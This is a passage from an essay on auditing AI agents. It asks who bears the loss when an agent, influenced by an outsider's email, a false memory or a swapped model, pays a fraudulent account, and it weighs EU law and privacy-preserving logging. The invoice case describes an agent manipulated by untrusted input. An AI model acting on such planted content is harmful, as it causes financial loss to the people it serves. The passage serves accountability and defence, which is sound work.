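*From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews 71 works on tracing what agents do. It distinguishes evidence that supports a conclusion from events that only influenced it. In its example, a false memory can cause an action without supporting any conclusion. In the invoice case, the email led to the payment but gave no good reason for it, whereas a phone call to the supplier would have given one. An investigator needs to trace both influences and supporting evidence, because the influences help explain the loss and the supporting evidence helps show whether the agent or its operator was careless.

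None of the benchmarks in the survey's catalogue tests the complete chain from an agent's sources to its final action, and few of the systems it covers report traces that reveal tampering. Wang and colleagues chose the works by following citations from 15 starting points, so they may have missed some. But without a benchmark that tests the complete chain, a company can't reliably estimate how often its investigators would find the right cause from traces.

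### Who answers for the loss

Even a perfect trace doesn't determine who should pay. The model provider controlled the replacement of M1, but its contract may have allowed that without notice. The tool server's owner reworded a description, perhaps for good reasons. The software maker wrote the summariser that dropped the manager's instruction, which the manager could reasonably expect the agent to follow. The company let an agent that reads outsiders' emails pay any account. The company seems to me most likely to bear the loss at first, because it could have prevented the payment most cheaply with a list of approved accounts.

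The agent can't bear the loss, since it has no legal personality or money of its own. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible for wrong information from its chatbot and rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was a separate legal entity.

EU law has more rules about keeping records than about sharing losses. The AI Act will require high-risk systems to log events automatically throughout their lifetime, and the companies that provide or use them will have to keep any logs they control for at least six months. These duties, like the Act's others for high-risk systems, begin in December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system. They probably won't cover the invoice agent.

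The Act specifies minimum log fields only for remote biometric identification. For other high-risk systems, the logs must help identify risks and substantial modifications, which arguably requires some record of new tools and models. Sharif argues that current logs undermine such rules because they don't distinguish what an agent did from what its user did.

None of this determines who pays for the wrong transfer. The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product and can make a manufacturer liable for a defective update. It compensates people for injury, damaged property or lost data, but doesn't cover a company's purely financial loss. In 2025, the European Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability.

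Under EU payment law, a bank that sends money to the account number in the payment order has generally met its obligation, even if the account belongs to a fraudster. Banks in the euro area must also warn a payer when the name and number don't match, and may owe a refund if they fail to check for a match.

That leaves contracts and each country's ordinary law on negligence. The company would be in a much stronger position if its contracts required the model provider to announce model replacements and the tool server's owner to announce new tool descriptions, and required both to keep records and produce them after a loss.

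### What the records reveal about people

Records detailed enough to trace a payment can also be used to trace a person. Flanagan describes a person who uses an agent because a disability makes websites hard to navigate, and a contractor who is looking for new work without telling current clients. If services can link an agent's actions to one another and to its user, they can learn about the disability or the job search from ordinary requests. Flanagan is particularly worried that identifiers meant to establish trust in agents could let services follow people from one context to another, much as advertisers already do on the web.

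One reply is to use identifiers that mean nothing to outsiders. Sharif points out that any observer can learn from a name like "payment-bot-alice" that Alice automates her payments, and recommends random characters instead. This hides her name, but two services that see the same random identifier can still link their records. Kühlewind and Birkholz suggest using a different identifier for each service where the services don't need to connect their records, or encrypting the shared identifier so that only a chosen auditor can read it. With encryption, an investigator can still join the records, but the auditor becomes a very attractive target for anyone who wants to track people.

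Another reply is to send less information. Kasselman and colleagues advise agents to ask for the fewest permissions a task needs, and companies to keep personal details out of tokens. The bank needs proof that the company authorised the payment, but not the manager's name or the conversation with the supplier. But Kühlewind and Birkholz warn that a shared trace number can still show an outside company roughly how large a task is and who took part in it before the request arrived. They suggest replacing the list of participants with an opaque identifier when a request leaves the organisation.

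Both Zhou and Sharif store hashes in place of messages, so an outsider who obtains the log can't read the supplier's email, but the company can still prove later which email the agent received. This protects long messages well but short ones badly. Somebody who knows everything in a payment order except an eight-digit account number has only 100 million possibilities to try, and an ordinary computer can hash them all in seconds or minutes to find the match. Adding a long random value to each message before hashing it prevents this, as long as the company keeps that value as secret as the message.

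Hashes also make deletion easier. Sharif recommends deleting audit records after a set period, in line with data protection law. If the log contains only hashes, the company can delete the supplier's email without breaking the chain. But after that nobody can show what the email said, so the company should keep it at least until the deadline for claims over the payment has passed.
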